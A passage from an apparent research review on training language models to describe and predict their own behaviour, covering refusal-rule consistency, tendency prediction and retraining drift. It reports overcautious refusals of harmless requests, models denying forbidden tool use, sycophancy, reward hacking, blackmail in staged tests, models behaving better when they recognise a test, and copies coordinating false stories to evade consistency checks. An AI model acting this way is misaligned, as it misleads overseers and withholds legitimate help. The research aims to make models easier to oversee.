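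This raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Eleven leading models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of questions. Most of them rarely acknowledged a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of such suggestions, but it also reported being influenced by 65% of the suggestions that had not changed its answer.

A model could get many of these cases right by naming the suggestion whenever its answer agreed with it. Users can already see whether the two agree, so this would tell them nothing new. CREDIT did better because it could partly distinguish answers that depended on a suggestion from answers that merely matched it. It still made mistakes in about one response in six, mostly by confusing these two kinds of answers.

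The range of training examples again mattered. Zhou and colleagues trained the main version on user suggestions, retrieved documents, the output of software tools and answers from other AI systems. It became better at reporting the influence of all four, and somewhat better with kinds of information it had not seen in training. A version trained only on user suggestions improved on those but became worse on the other kinds.

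## Rewarding agreement between what a model says and what it does

Zhou and colleagues corrected a model's statement about its answer without changing the answer. A developer can instead reward the model whenever the statement and the answer agree, and let training change either one. Pres and colleagues do this with Self-CTRL for a model's general descriptions of its behavior, such as the rule a chatbot gives for when it refuses requests.

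Models often break the rules they state. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, prompted four models to state their rules for 45 kinds of harmful request, then sent them requests of each kind. Llama-3.3-70B's stated rule for 36 of the 45 categories was to refuse every request, but on average only 21% of its responses in those categories matched the rule. Across all categories, the match ranged from 25% for Llama to 80% for OpenAI's o4-mini, whose rules for 13 categories were too vague to score. Llama refused 56% of the original harmful requests but only 19% of the reworded ones.

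### How one update works

Self-CTRL uses pairs of prompts. One is an ordinary request, and the other asks the model how it handles requests of that kind. Each update has four steps:

1. The model describes itself several times and, in separate conversations, responds to the request several times.
2. The training procedure picks one response as a reference, usually the most probable one, and scores each description by how well it fits that response.
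3. It then picks a reference description and scores each response by how well it fits that description.
4. It makes descriptions and responses that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

A weight λ divides the training between the two sides:

loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × description loss

The procedure trains only the descriptions when λ = 0, only the behaviour when λ = 1, and both at once when λ = 0.5. Training the descriptions and training the behaviour correspond to the two terms in the gradient of any self-prediction objective, and λ sets their relative weight.

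Suppose the reference response is a refusal. If four of eight descriptions predict a refusal and score 1, and the other four score 0, the update makes the first four more likely. If all eight score the same, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that request.

Using one reference response also hides variation. A model that refuses a request 60% of the time looks the same as one that always refuses it. Pres and colleagues note that comparing every description with every response would capture this variation better.

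### A hundred named coins

Pres and colleagues first tested the method on a task where a formula can check the description. They gave names to 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out sequences of flips for each coin. The model also had to write a short program stating the coin's probability of heads. It learned different things about different coins:

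| Coins | Saw example flips | Was told the probability | Used in Self-CTRL | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | yes | no | already high | – |
| 40 | yes | no | yes | −0.23 | 0.65 |
| 10 | yes | no | no | 0.24 | 0.64 |

R² measures how well the stated probabilities fit the share of heads in the model's own flips. It is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 if stating the average share of heads for every coin would fit equally well, and negative if that would fit better. Before Self-CTRL, the model could imitate a coin it had only seen flipped, but it could not state how biased the coin was.

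The match score was the logarithmic score per flip. If a sequence contains h heads and t tails, a stated probability p earns

[h ln p + t ln(1 − p)] / (h + t)

If the model writes 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.7 probability of heads gets a reward of −0.61, compared with −0.69 for stating 0.5 and −0.76 for stating 0.9. Pres and colleagues trained only the model's descriptions and put a KL penalty on its flips, so it wasn't rewarded for always writing heads and stating a probability of 1.

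The results on the ten held-out coins show that the model had learned more than 40 separate numbers. A comparison model that was told the true probabilities of all the other 90 coins did no better on these ten, with an R² of 0.62. But ten coins make a noisy test. Before Self-CTRL, the model had received the same kind of training on the groups of 40 and 10, yet one group started at −0.23 and the other at 0.24. The larger group's improvement is therefore more reliable evidence, although those coins were part of the training.

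### Rules for refusing requests

The second experiment used the same Llama model and 756 requests from SpecEval, a dataset that tests whether models follow principles such as respecting privacy. Pres and colleagues sorted the requests into ten categories and left two categories out of training. For each category, the model had to describe in two or three sentences what it would and would not write, and under what conditions.

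No formula can check whether a response follows a rule written in plain English, so the researchers used a jury of eight copies of Llama with different instructions. Four favoured a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and four rejected one. Each juror estimated the probability that the response followed the rule, and the match score was the average of these estimates.

| | Original model | Descriptions only (λ = 0) | Both (λ = 0.5) | Behaviour only (λ = 1) |
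|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted refusals that came true | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Gain from reading the rule | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | 15% | below 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% or 3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

For the top row, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the model's rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse under that rule. The original model refused 36% of them. After training on descriptions, it refused 92%, and it still answered 99% of the requests that Gemini predicted it would answer.

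The rules became more accurate partly because they prohibited less. In one example, a user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements and flag minority candidates who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The original model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help anyway, and the jury scored the rule and response together as 0. After training on descriptions, the model still offered to help, but its rule prohibited only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives, and the score was 1. The new rule is more accurate, but a reader can tell that the model will help with discrimination only by noticing that the rule no longer mentions it.

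Some of the new rules had little to do with their category. For example, the trained model's rule for requests about human control over AI now prohibited help with hacking credit card systems and committing suicide. When a user asked for a policy giving an AI assistant final say over a company's projects, the model wrote the policy. The jurors had instructions to reject any rule that wasn't relevant to the request, but they gave this rule full marks too.

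Training the behaviour had the opposite effect in these examples. The model kept a broad rule and refused to screen the applicants or write the policy. It answered almost none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, but its refusal rate on harmless requests also rose to 10%, from either 1% or 3% (the paper gives both figures). In one example, it refused to suggest harsh comebacks for a bullied girl in a story.

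### Why the safer model's rules were less useful

The second row of the table comes from 400 borderline requests that Gemini wrote without seeing the model's rules. Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each one, with and without the rule. The gain is

(accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

It is 1 if the rule removes every error and negative if the rule makes predictions worse.

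Before training, Gemini was right 73.0% of the time without the rule, and a gain of −0.09 implies about 70.6% with it. After training on descriptions, it was right 73.2% of the time without the rule and about 95% with it. This is a large improvement, but it may be partly because the new rules are narrow. If the model answers most borderline requests, a reader given a rule that excludes only extreme harms will usually be right to expect an answer. The accuracy of always guessing that the model will answer would be a useful baseline.

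After the model was trained on behaviour, Gemini's predictions were correct 78.5% of the time without the rule and, by the same calculation, about 72% of the time with it. Accuracy with the rule was therefore roughly the same as before training. The gain from reading the rule fell because the model had become easier to predict without it.

Pres and colleagues attribute this to the vagueness of Llama's original rules. Many kinds of cautious behaviour satisfy a vague rule, so training pushed the model towards general caution, which a reader expects from a chatbot anyway. They add that the model may have learned to follow its rules on the training requests but not on new ones. The jurors were copies of Llama and may have interpreted the rules differently from Gemini, so Gemini could still fail to predict a response that satisfied them.

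The stated rule may not have been needed to change the behaviour. In a comparison run, the researchers rewarded responses that a judge endorsed without seeing any rule. The model trained this way did slightly better than the behaviour-trained one on the requests that Gemini wrote from the rules.

Mixed training lost some of the gain on each side, but far less than half. As the model became more cautious, its rules changed to match. Mixed training also produced the highest jury score on new requests from the training categories, 0.86, compared with 0.84 for training on descriptions alone and 0.77 for behaviour alone. Pres and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

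### Refusing everything and saying so

To discourage the model from refusing every request and truthfully saying so, Pres and colleagues added a second reward whenever they trained behaviour:

reward = jury score + 0.4 × engagement score

A separate judge gives the engagement score, which is high if the model tries to help or if its rule gives it good reason to decline the request. A needless refusal lowers the total reward by up to 0.4, so it increases the total only if it raises the jury score by more than that loss. The researchers also mixed in ordinary training on following instructions, which rewards useful answers directly.

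Both measures have drawbacks. The engagement score requires another judgement for every response, and the ordinary training pulls the model towards answers that have nothing to do with its rules. Refusals of harmless requests still rose. In mixed training, the engagement score also can't rule out the trivial solution by itself, because the rule can change. If the rule becomes "I refuse everything", every refusal has a good reason and gets full marks. The model therefore depends on the ordinary training to keep it helpful.

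### Rules that fit any behaviour

Descriptions can also become so vague that they convey almost nothing, as when models gave "be safe" as their rule for every kind of request. The principles in SpecEval made this easy because they overlapped and some were very broad, so one sentence could cover many of them.

Pres and colleagues sorted the principles into ten categories that were more distinct and replaced the open question with a structured one adapted from Mittal. The new question asks for concrete criteria for refusing, but it also assumes that the model refuses something in every category. A model that refuses almost nothing must still name something, which may be why rules about AI control mentioned credit cards.

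The jury makes vague rules harder to satisfy. A single judge might decide that almost anything is "safe", but eight judges with conflicting moral views are less likely to all agree. The jury requires eight judgements instead of one, and small judge models give noisy scores. The judges also share weights, so they can make the same mistakes, as they seem to have done with the irrelevant rules.

Ideally, each juror would read the rule and predict the response, as the formula does for the coins. But the jurors' predicted probabilities hardly varied, and they tended to judge whether a response was good rather than whether the rule predicted it. The researchers settled for asking them whether the response followed the rule, a compromise they call the biggest limitation of this experiment.

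Suppose the rule is "I will not explain how to make explosives", and a user asks how miners use them. A helpful answer and a refusal both follow the rule, so the jury can give either one full marks, even though nobody could tell from the rule which to expect. A juror who had to predict the response would need to favour one, and would lose marks if the other occurred. Under that kind of scoring, a vague rule can't fit every outcome, just as a predicted 0.5 chance of heads can't fit 70 heads in 100 flips as well as a predicted 0.7 chance.

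### A model that almost never refused

Qwen3-8B answered nearly all the training requests, which created a problem that rewording the question wouldn't fix. The requests could show whether a rule allowed the model to answer, but not when it should refuse. For example, if a model has answered 100 requests for recipes, "I answer everything" and "I answer everything except questions about weapons" fit that record equally well.

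The jury was almost unanimous from the first step, and Qwen's match score started much higher than Llama's. With so little disagreement, the scores provided little signal for favoring one description over another. The average match still rose to about 0.8, but the rules barely helped readers predict Qwen's behavior. As before training, readers could predict when Qwen would answer but did poorly at predicting when it would refuse. Guo and colleagues had found the same gap when their data contained almost no changes from answering to refusing.

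Training on behaviour made Qwen safer on HarmBench, although Qwen also refused more harmless requests. Both models had similar final match scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the difference in what the models' rules revealed.

Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests close to the line between answering and refusing, so that the model does both. They did not try this in training. The developer would first have to find that line, which differs between models and may move during training. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which also uses reinforcement learning to improve models' answers about their own behaviour, suggests searching separately for revealing prompt edits for each model. That would make the test more useful, but the developer could no longer reuse one fixed set of questions.

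### When behaviour should change to fit the description

Changing the behaviour is a fault if the aim is an accurate report, as it was for the commuter who cycles in the rain. But a company whose chatbot breaks a sensible privacy rule would want to change the chatbot, not the rule. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues distinguish objectives for accurate self-description from those that use a model's own standards to improve it.

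Models often describe themselves as better than they are. *AgentHabit* (2026) compares what 14 models say about their working habits with what they do. The models were asked about their typical behaviour, not their ideal, and in 96.4% of their answers they said they admit mistakes openly. They did so in only 22.9% of the observed cases. Training a model to match that description would improve its behaviour.

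The description is not always a good standard. Mittal's four models stated the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories, so they can't all be stating the right one. A description can also be clear and accurate but state a bad rule. Pres and colleagues describe a model that refuses every request that contains the word "bomb" and no others. An overseer could predict its refusals perfectly, but it would refuse to discuss the Second World War and would answer questions about poison. In such a case, it makes sense to train the description first, so that people can see the rule before deciding whether the model should follow it.

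In the refusal experiment, no person made that decision. Llama wrote the rules, and copies of Llama judged whether its responses followed them. This worked reasonably well because Llama's original rules were mostly cautious. If a model's stated rules were harmful, the same procedure would reward the model for following them. Human judges would not fully solve this either because, according to the position paper, people are easily persuaded by explanations that merely sound plausible.

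Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, show how rewarding agreement can reinforce a fault. They took 108 models trained to misbehave and applied seven methods that make a model's answers agree across different samples or wordings. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But they usually increased sycophancy, reducing it in only about a quarter of the runs. Africa and Mani suggest the results differ because reward hacking takes many forms and is easily disrupted, while agreeing with the user is a stable habit that persists when the wording changes.

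None of the seven methods compares a model's description with its behaviour, so this is only indirect evidence about Self-CTRL. The rise in sycophancy also almost disappeared in models that had already received standard training to follow instructions, as Llama had in the refusal experiment. The advice to correct stable faults first and test the model again afterwards applies to both kinds of training.

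Agreement may also fail to carry over to the situations that matter most. In a LessWrong discussion of the post *rl creates split personas*, a commenter suggested this kind of training for models that cheat on some tasks but predict that they won't. Someone objected that training in simple set-ups gives little reason to expect agreement in very different ones. Self-CTRL improved agreement in the two categories left out of its training. But Pres and colleagues did not test requests designed to make the model break its rules, and they expect the method to miss behaviour that rarely appears in training.

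### Skills that are hard to put into words

A good rule can still leave out something useful. An experienced nurse may decide whom to see first partly from how patients look, without being able to say exactly what she noticed. If her written rule mentioned only temperature and her hospital paid her for matching it, she might stop considering how patients look. Her decisions would be easier to check, but some patients would wait too long.

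Pres and colleagues have the same worry about Self-CTRL. In their position paper, they accept that losing some accuracy could be worthwhile in high-stakes work if it lets people check the model, but they don't settle when consistency becomes harmful rigidity.

In the refusal experiment, Llama's accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two percentage points of its original 62%. But that test used only 200 multiple-choice questions, and the training concerned when to refuse, not how to solve problems. A stronger test would be to train a model to follow its own account of a skill, such as playing chess or diagnosing illness, and then measure whether the model had become worse at that skill.

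## When training on a behavioural record changes the behaviour

Rewarding a model when its predictions agree with its behaviour can push it to change that behaviour. Training on a fixed record includes no such reward, but the behaviour can still drift, which leaves the record out of date. Blandfort and Pawar measured this drift in models that learned to predict their general tendencies instead of single answers. They first tested how well models could predict these tendencies without special training.

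### Predicting a rate

The study used nine public evaluations, each of which measures how often a model does something:

| Evaluation | Rate to predict |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | How often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees |
| Capability | How often it answers exam questions correctly |
| Reward hacking | How often it picks a wrong exam answer that carries more points |
| DiscrimEval | How much its decisions on loans, jobs and parole favour one group over another |
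| PropensityBench | How often it uses a forbidden tool under growing pressure |
| τ²-bench, violations | How often, as an airline's agent, it makes a change that the rules forbid |
| τ²-bench, transfers | How often it passes the customer to a human |
| MASK | How often it asserts, under pressure, something it otherwise denies |
| Agentic misalignment | How often it resorts to blackmail, leaks secrets or lets someone die in a staged scenario |

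In the sycophancy test, the model answers 20 questions in each of many exam subjects, and a simulated user insists on a different option after each answer. The model has to predict how often it gives up a correct answer in each subject. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so it can score well even if all its estimates are too low, as long as they are higher for the subjects where it gives in more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0, as Llama-3.3-70B did by predicting 0% throughout.

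With so few questions per subject, chance affects the measured rates. Suppose the true rates average 30% and typically differ from that average by 10 percentage points. Measuring each one with 20 questions adds an error of about the same size, so even perfect predictions of the true rates would have a correlation of only about 0.70 with the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling. They estimated it for each combination of model and evaluation and excluded those below 0.71. They also excluded models that behaved identically in every condition, because there was no pattern to predict.

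### Taking the self out of the question

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without self-knowledge. If it was trained on a lot of text about chatbots, it could guess where chatbots tend to give in and be right about itself because it is a typical one. The researchers therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model's behaviour, and gave the tested model's behavioural record to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4.

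| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | – |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | – | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | – |

Asking the model about itself did not help, although more information did. Even with the exact questions, the models typically reached only 27% of the noise ceiling. The average of other models' measured behaviour, which can be obtained without questioning the model, correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.53.

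The 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, and an average is less noisy than a single answer, so a fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's. If the answers contained much self-knowledge, the gap should be larger.

The models did have distinctive habits that they could have reported. If the average of other models' rates correlates at 0.6 with a model's own rates, and the noise ceiling is 0.9, the share of the pattern specific to that model is

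1 − (0.6 / 0.9)² = 0.56

By this measure, only about 4% of the pattern on the capability test was specific to one model, since models mostly do badly on the same subjects. For τ²-bench violations, the figure was about 97%. Failing to show self-knowledge is therefore weak evidence of lacking it on the first test and much stronger evidence on the second, though the airline conversations are long and hard to forecast from their opening. The models' answers to the exact questions added a little to what could be predicted from other models' behaviour, with a correlation of 0.12 after accounting for that behaviour, but this could come from reading the questions well.

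*AgentHabit* found more agreement with a simpler measure. It asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about 23 working habits, and the option a model chose most often matched its most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choice. But it didn't include a question about AI agents in general, so we can't tell how much of this agreement came from knowing how assistants usually work.

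Self-reports may be more useful within a single conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on four tasks. When a model stated its intentions and then acted in the same conversation, its actions matched its intentions about as well as people's do, provided the questions were about the specific behaviour rather than broad personality traits. Across separate conversations, they matched only for behaviours that depended little on the immediate prompt. The agreement within a conversation could partly arise because the model can still see its statement and act to fit it.

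### Leading models did no better

The study's twelve models included six small or mid-sized models. The other six were three leading models from mid-2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each counted once with a reasoning step and once without. On the four evaluations where the researchers could compare the groups, the leading models' reports from a description scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models'. The uncertainty ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

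With the exact questions, the leading models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32. But the leading models did equally well when asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves, and their answers fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. They seem to have been better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but unable to identify which tendencies were their own.

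*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models in a quick experiment. Without a system prompt identifying them, the latest Claude and OpenAI models could name their family but not their version or size. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of general capability. Models barely changed their estimates even after using the web and writing code to test themselves, except when they worked out how recent their training data was. Variengien suggests that models may base their self-estimates more on text about earlier models than on their own behaviour.

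### A more flattering answer

A model's predictions are more favourable when the question is about itself than when it is about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, naming the model lowered the predicted rate by 15 percentage points, or by 9 points when the exact test questions were shown. On the capability test, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the predicted rate.

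When models rate themselves more favourably than AI agents in general, the self-rating can be the more accurate of the two. On reward hacking, the models' reports about themselves were on average only 2 points too low, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. On PropensityBench, both were far too low, by 42 points for the model itself and 35 for AI agents in general. Over all nine evaluations, answers about the model itself were 19 points below the measured rates, and answers about AI agents in general were 7 points below.

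Explaining the test more fully sometimes made a model's denial stronger. One Gemini model predicted it would choose the high-scoring option in the reward-hacking test 75% of the time. After the researchers explained that this meant picking a wrong answer to get points, its average prediction fell to 0%.

### Training on the record

Blandfort and Pawar then tried to teach four models about their own tendencies. They needed a habit that differs between models, because a model could predict a shared habit from general knowledge. They chose the acquiescence gap, which measures how much a model's answers depend on whether agreement means saying yes or no.

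Suppose the behaviour is wanting more influence. A model can show it by answering yes to "Would you like more influence?" or no to "Would you turn down more influence?" If it shows the behaviour on 80% of the first type of question and 50% of the second, its gap is 0.30. A model that showed the behaviour equally often with both wordings would have a gap of 0.

The questions came from a collection of tests by Anthropic with 151 categories, separate from the nine evaluations. Each training example showed the model several related questions and asked how many out of 100 like them it would answer with yes. The label was the model's own measured rate, such as 83. The researchers tested the trained models on 40 categories that they had left out of training, then measured the models' behaviour again. In this table, "old" means behaviour before training and "new" means behaviour after it:

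| Model | Correlation before training | After training, with old behaviour | After training, with new behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 | 0.269 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.117 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.042 |

Gemma's row shows the training working as intended. Its predictions improved from 0.761 to 0.949, and its gap moved by only about 5 percentage points, so the old record was still nearly correct. Gemma's predictions therefore score almost the same against its old behaviour as against its new behaviour.

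Training Qwen on a record of its behaviour changes that behaviour. Qwen's predictions about itself then have a correlation of 0.949 with the original record but 0.851 with its current behaviour, so a developer who checked them only against the record would overestimate how accurately Qwen predicts itself.

Llama's behaviour drifted most, by 27 points. Its predictions correlated much more strongly with its new behaviour than with its old, which is evidence against Blandfort and Pawar's claim that it partly describes the model it used to be. The closer fit to the new behaviour resembles the coupling that Guo and colleagues found under KL regularisation, but the new behaviour may also have been easier to predict.

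Correlation also can't show whether Llama predicted the size of the gap correctly. If it predicted gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 when its new gaps were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation would be perfect even though every prediction was 0.3 too low. Llama's predictions could therefore rank the questions correctly by gap size and still reflect the levels from before training. The four rows do support the claim that the choice of record matters more when behaviour changes more.

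### Becoming easier for anyone to predict

The researchers also checked whether the training carried over to the nine evaluations. Gemma seemed to improve on DiscrimEval, where the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose from 0.00 to 0.41.

But the average of other models' behaviour also became a better predictor of Gemma, by 0.12. That average contains no information from Gemma, so it could improve only if Gemma had started to behave more like the others. A diner who used to choose freely and now always orders the dish of the day becomes easier for every waiter to predict, whether or not she has learned anything about her own tastes. Subtracting this change leaves

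0.41 − 0.12 = 0.29

as an estimate of what Gemma learned about itself.

The subtraction is a rough correction, because a rise in one correlation need not produce an equal rise in the other. For DeepSeek it gives a gain of 0.14, although DeepSeek's self-reports improved by only 0.04. The rest comes from DeepSeek becoming less typical, which made the average of other models a worse predictor. The paper also calculates small gains for Llama and Qwen, but elsewhere it excludes their DiscrimEval behaviour as too noisy to score.

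Gemma's self-reports became more accurate only on DiscrimEval. Their accuracy fell on sycophancy (the correlation went from −0.11 to −0.34) and changed little on capability, and they remained uninformative on PropensityBench. The average correlation across the four evaluations rose only from 0.03 to 0.07.

In another version, the labels stated how far a model's rate was from a typical model's, for example −17. A model can't learn these labels by learning what most models do. Using these labels raised Gemma's estimated gain on DiscrimEval to 0.40, but DeepSeek improved only on sycophancy and gained nothing on DiscrimEval.

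### The fixed-point problem

The obvious remedy for an outdated record is to measure the trained model and train again with new labels. But the second round of training can also change the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem and write one round as

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behaviour of M)

Here M₀ is the original model, and M is the model whose behaviour supplies the labels. Each round trains M₀ to predict the behaviour of the previous round's model. A fixed point is a model that behaves like the one that supplied its labels, so what it learned about that model is also true of itself.

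Suppose a chatbot refuses 40% of borderline requests, and training it to report a refusal rate of x% changes its actual rate to (30 + x/2)%. After developers train it to report 40%, it refuses 50%. They start again from the original chatbot and train it to report 50%, and it then refuses 55%. When they repeat the process with 55%, it refuses 57.5%. The gap between the reported and actual rates halves each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, and both rates converge on 60%.

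Repeated rounds converge when a change in the labels causes a smaller change in the behaviour. Here, changing the label by 10 points changes the refusal rate by only 5. If raising the label instead lowered the refusal rate by the same number of points, so that training on x% led to a rate of (100 − x)%, the rate would alternate between 60% and 40% forever and the chatbot's report would always be wrong.

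A general version of this condition comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, who studied predictions that change the data on which developers later retrain the model. A bank, for example, may charge risky borrowers more interest and thereby make them more likely to default. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly a change in the model shifts the data, γ how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β how quickly its slope changes with the model or the data. After each round, the distance from the stable model is then at most εβ/γ times what it was before. For example, if εβ/γ is 0.5, each round at least halves it. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may never settle if any one of the conditions fails. Large neural networks don't have a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum,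 so for language models the theorem is a guide and not a guarantee.

Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round. They describe Gemma as close to a fixed point because its behaviour barely changed, which is reasonable for that round. But a large first drift, like Llama's, doesn't show that repetition would fail. If finetuning changed Llama in the same way whatever the labels were, a second round from the original model would produce the same behaviour again, so the new labels would be correct. In that setup, only drift that depends on the labels prevents convergence, and measuring it takes at least two rounds with different labels. A developer who instead continued from the latest model could add the same shift again in every round.

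A wrong forecast can score better than the fixed point. At 60%, the chatbot's forecast is accurate and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If it predicted that it would refuse every request, it would refuse 80% of them and score a better 0.20. Repeated training on records doesn't push the model towards that wrong forecast, because each round treats the labels as fixed. But it can still raise the chatbot's refusal rate on borderline requests from 40% to 60% without anyone having decided that it should.

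### Why a tendency is harder to report than an answer

The researchers used Binder and colleagues' method to train four models to predict single answers, but the models' self-reports on the benchmark evaluations hardly improved. The average correlation went from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama, from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.03 to −0.03 for Gemma and from 0.02 to 0.04 for DeepSeek. Training on rates did not consistently improve models' predictions of their behaviour on exact test questions.

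Blandfort and Pawar suggest that predicting a single answer and predicting a rate of behaviour need different information. A model already computes its answer to a single prompt, but no single forward pass contains the fact that it gives in to 30% of users. That rate results from applying the same weights to many conversations. If so, training can only teach the model to associate a family of questions with a number, which would explain why the gains are so narrow.

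The success on the 40 left-out categories doesn't fit this account perfectly, because the models had seen no rates for those categories to memorise. They may have learned a broader rule about which wordings make them say yes, or worked out their answers to the sample questions and estimated a rate from those. The researchers present their account as a hypothesis and propose several tests, such as having a model write out its answer to a question before predicting its behaviour, or looking for the rates in an open model's activations.

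### Ignorance or denial

A model that always claims it would never use a forbidden tool may be unable to predict how often it would, or it may have learned to deny using the tool. The researchers tried to separate these explanations with a method from opinion surveys. The model sees a list of actions and gives only the number it would take. Comparing its totals with and without the sensitive action on the list gives an estimate of how often it would take that action, without requiring a direct admission. Across six smaller models and four evaluations, these estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour, so the method did not reveal a hidden ability to predict that behaviour.

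Llama 4 Maverick predicted 0% throughout PropensityBench until the researchers asked in slang and added that models do this all the time. Its predictions then correlated with its behaviour at 0.47. The same wording didn't work on the other models. Maverick's result shows that a model can flatly deny a behaviour and still have information that helps predict it, but that information could be general knowledge about AI systems. The experiments can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

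Another limit is that the models that reasoned before answering did so only with low effort, and more reasoning might improve their predictions or change their behaviour. All nine tests are also public, so models may have read about them. This should make their own behaviour easier for them to predict, which strengthens the negative result. But models may also recognise a test and behave better than they would in real use. In the agentic misalignment scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved, and the study can't show whether they would also behave well outside a test.

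## Whether better self-prediction helps overseers or the model

If Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 behaved well in the staged scenarios because they recognised a test, training them to predict what they did there would teach them how they behave when tested. An overseer might take those predictions as a guide to how the models behave in real use. The training might also make the models better at telling tests from real use. Binder and colleagues and Lindsey expect that self-knowledge could make models easier to understand, but also better at deceiving people.

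### What a model may need to know about itself

An overseer might ask a model that manages a company's computers whether it would refuse an employee's request to delete a customer's files. The model could answer from what it has read about AI assistants, but if it is more obedient than most, that answer will be wrong. To answer more accurately, it may have to know which system it is, and the models that Variengien questioned knew this only roughly.

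To predict itself well, a model may also have to know whether it is in a test. Suppose it refuses 95% of requests that look like tests and 60% of those that look real, and developers train it to predict itself on equal numbers of both. If it can't tell them apart, its best forecast is a 77.5% chance of refusal every time, which gives an average Brier score of 0.174. If it can, it forecasts 95% for tests and 60% for real requests, and its score improves to 0.144. If it refused equally often in both cases, telling them apart would not improve its score. The objective therefore rewards a model for recognising tests only if it already behaves differently in them.

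Self-prediction also involves predicting copies, because developers check a prediction by running the model in a separate conversation. The model has to predict what another copy of itself will do without communicating with it. Binder and colleagues worry that this skill could weaken consistency checks, in which overseers question copies of a model separately and look for contradictions. Copies that can predict each other's answers could more easily keep a false story consistent.

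Some self-prediction questions require none of this knowledge. A model can predict the second letter of its answer without knowing its own name or whether anyone is testing it. The argument that self-prediction training is harmful is stronger when the training questions are about sensitive behaviour that changes with the setting.

### Which kinds of training reward this knowledge

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes situational awareness as the skill of applying general knowledge to one's own case. For example, a model that has read a great deal about how companies train chatbots becomes more situationally aware when it uses this knowledge to work out what its own supervisors are looking for. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its architecture and training.

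Ngo and colleagues expect ordinary training on human ratings to reward this skill. A model is better calibrated if it knows what it knows, follows requests better if it understands what people want from AI systems, and chooses better plans if it knows its own abilities. Rewards for accurate confidence, like the one Damani and colleagues designed, train calibration directly.

Ngo and colleagues warn that a model might behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in its reward only where it expects supervisors not to notice. If supervisors penalise the misbehaviour they catch, they may teach the model which kinds go unnoticed, and then be unable to tell whether it has improved. The paper cites an early parallel from an experiment with digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. The organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stop an unwanted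 behaviour, and resume it afterwards. Selection alone produced this, so a model could end up doing something similar without a deliberate plan. But most of the paper's argument concerns future systems, and it offers little direct evidence that current training has this result.

In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that knowing its own place in the world helps a language model only a little in pre-training, where it learns to predict huge amounts of text, most of it written by people. They argue that this knowledge, called situational awareness, helps more in reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions affect its reward. One reader objected that developers now select their training text more carefully, so a model should benefit more from understanding how they select it. The reply was that situational awareness does matter in pre-training,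 but less than in reinforcement learning.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that situational awareness could help a model even in pre-training. For example, the model might have to predict its own output if some of it appears in the training text. Such text would be a small part of pre-training, but every example in self-prediction training is about the model's own output. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, adding a self-prediction objective could lead a model to understand its situation earlier. They consider that understanding a precondition for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal.

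How much harm self-prediction training adds depends on what models would learn without it. If they already learn about their situation through reinforcement learning, leaving out self-prediction training would protect developers very little. Models also develop some ability to predict themselves when this isn't a training goal, as in *Me, Myself, and π*.

### Two explanations for a good test result

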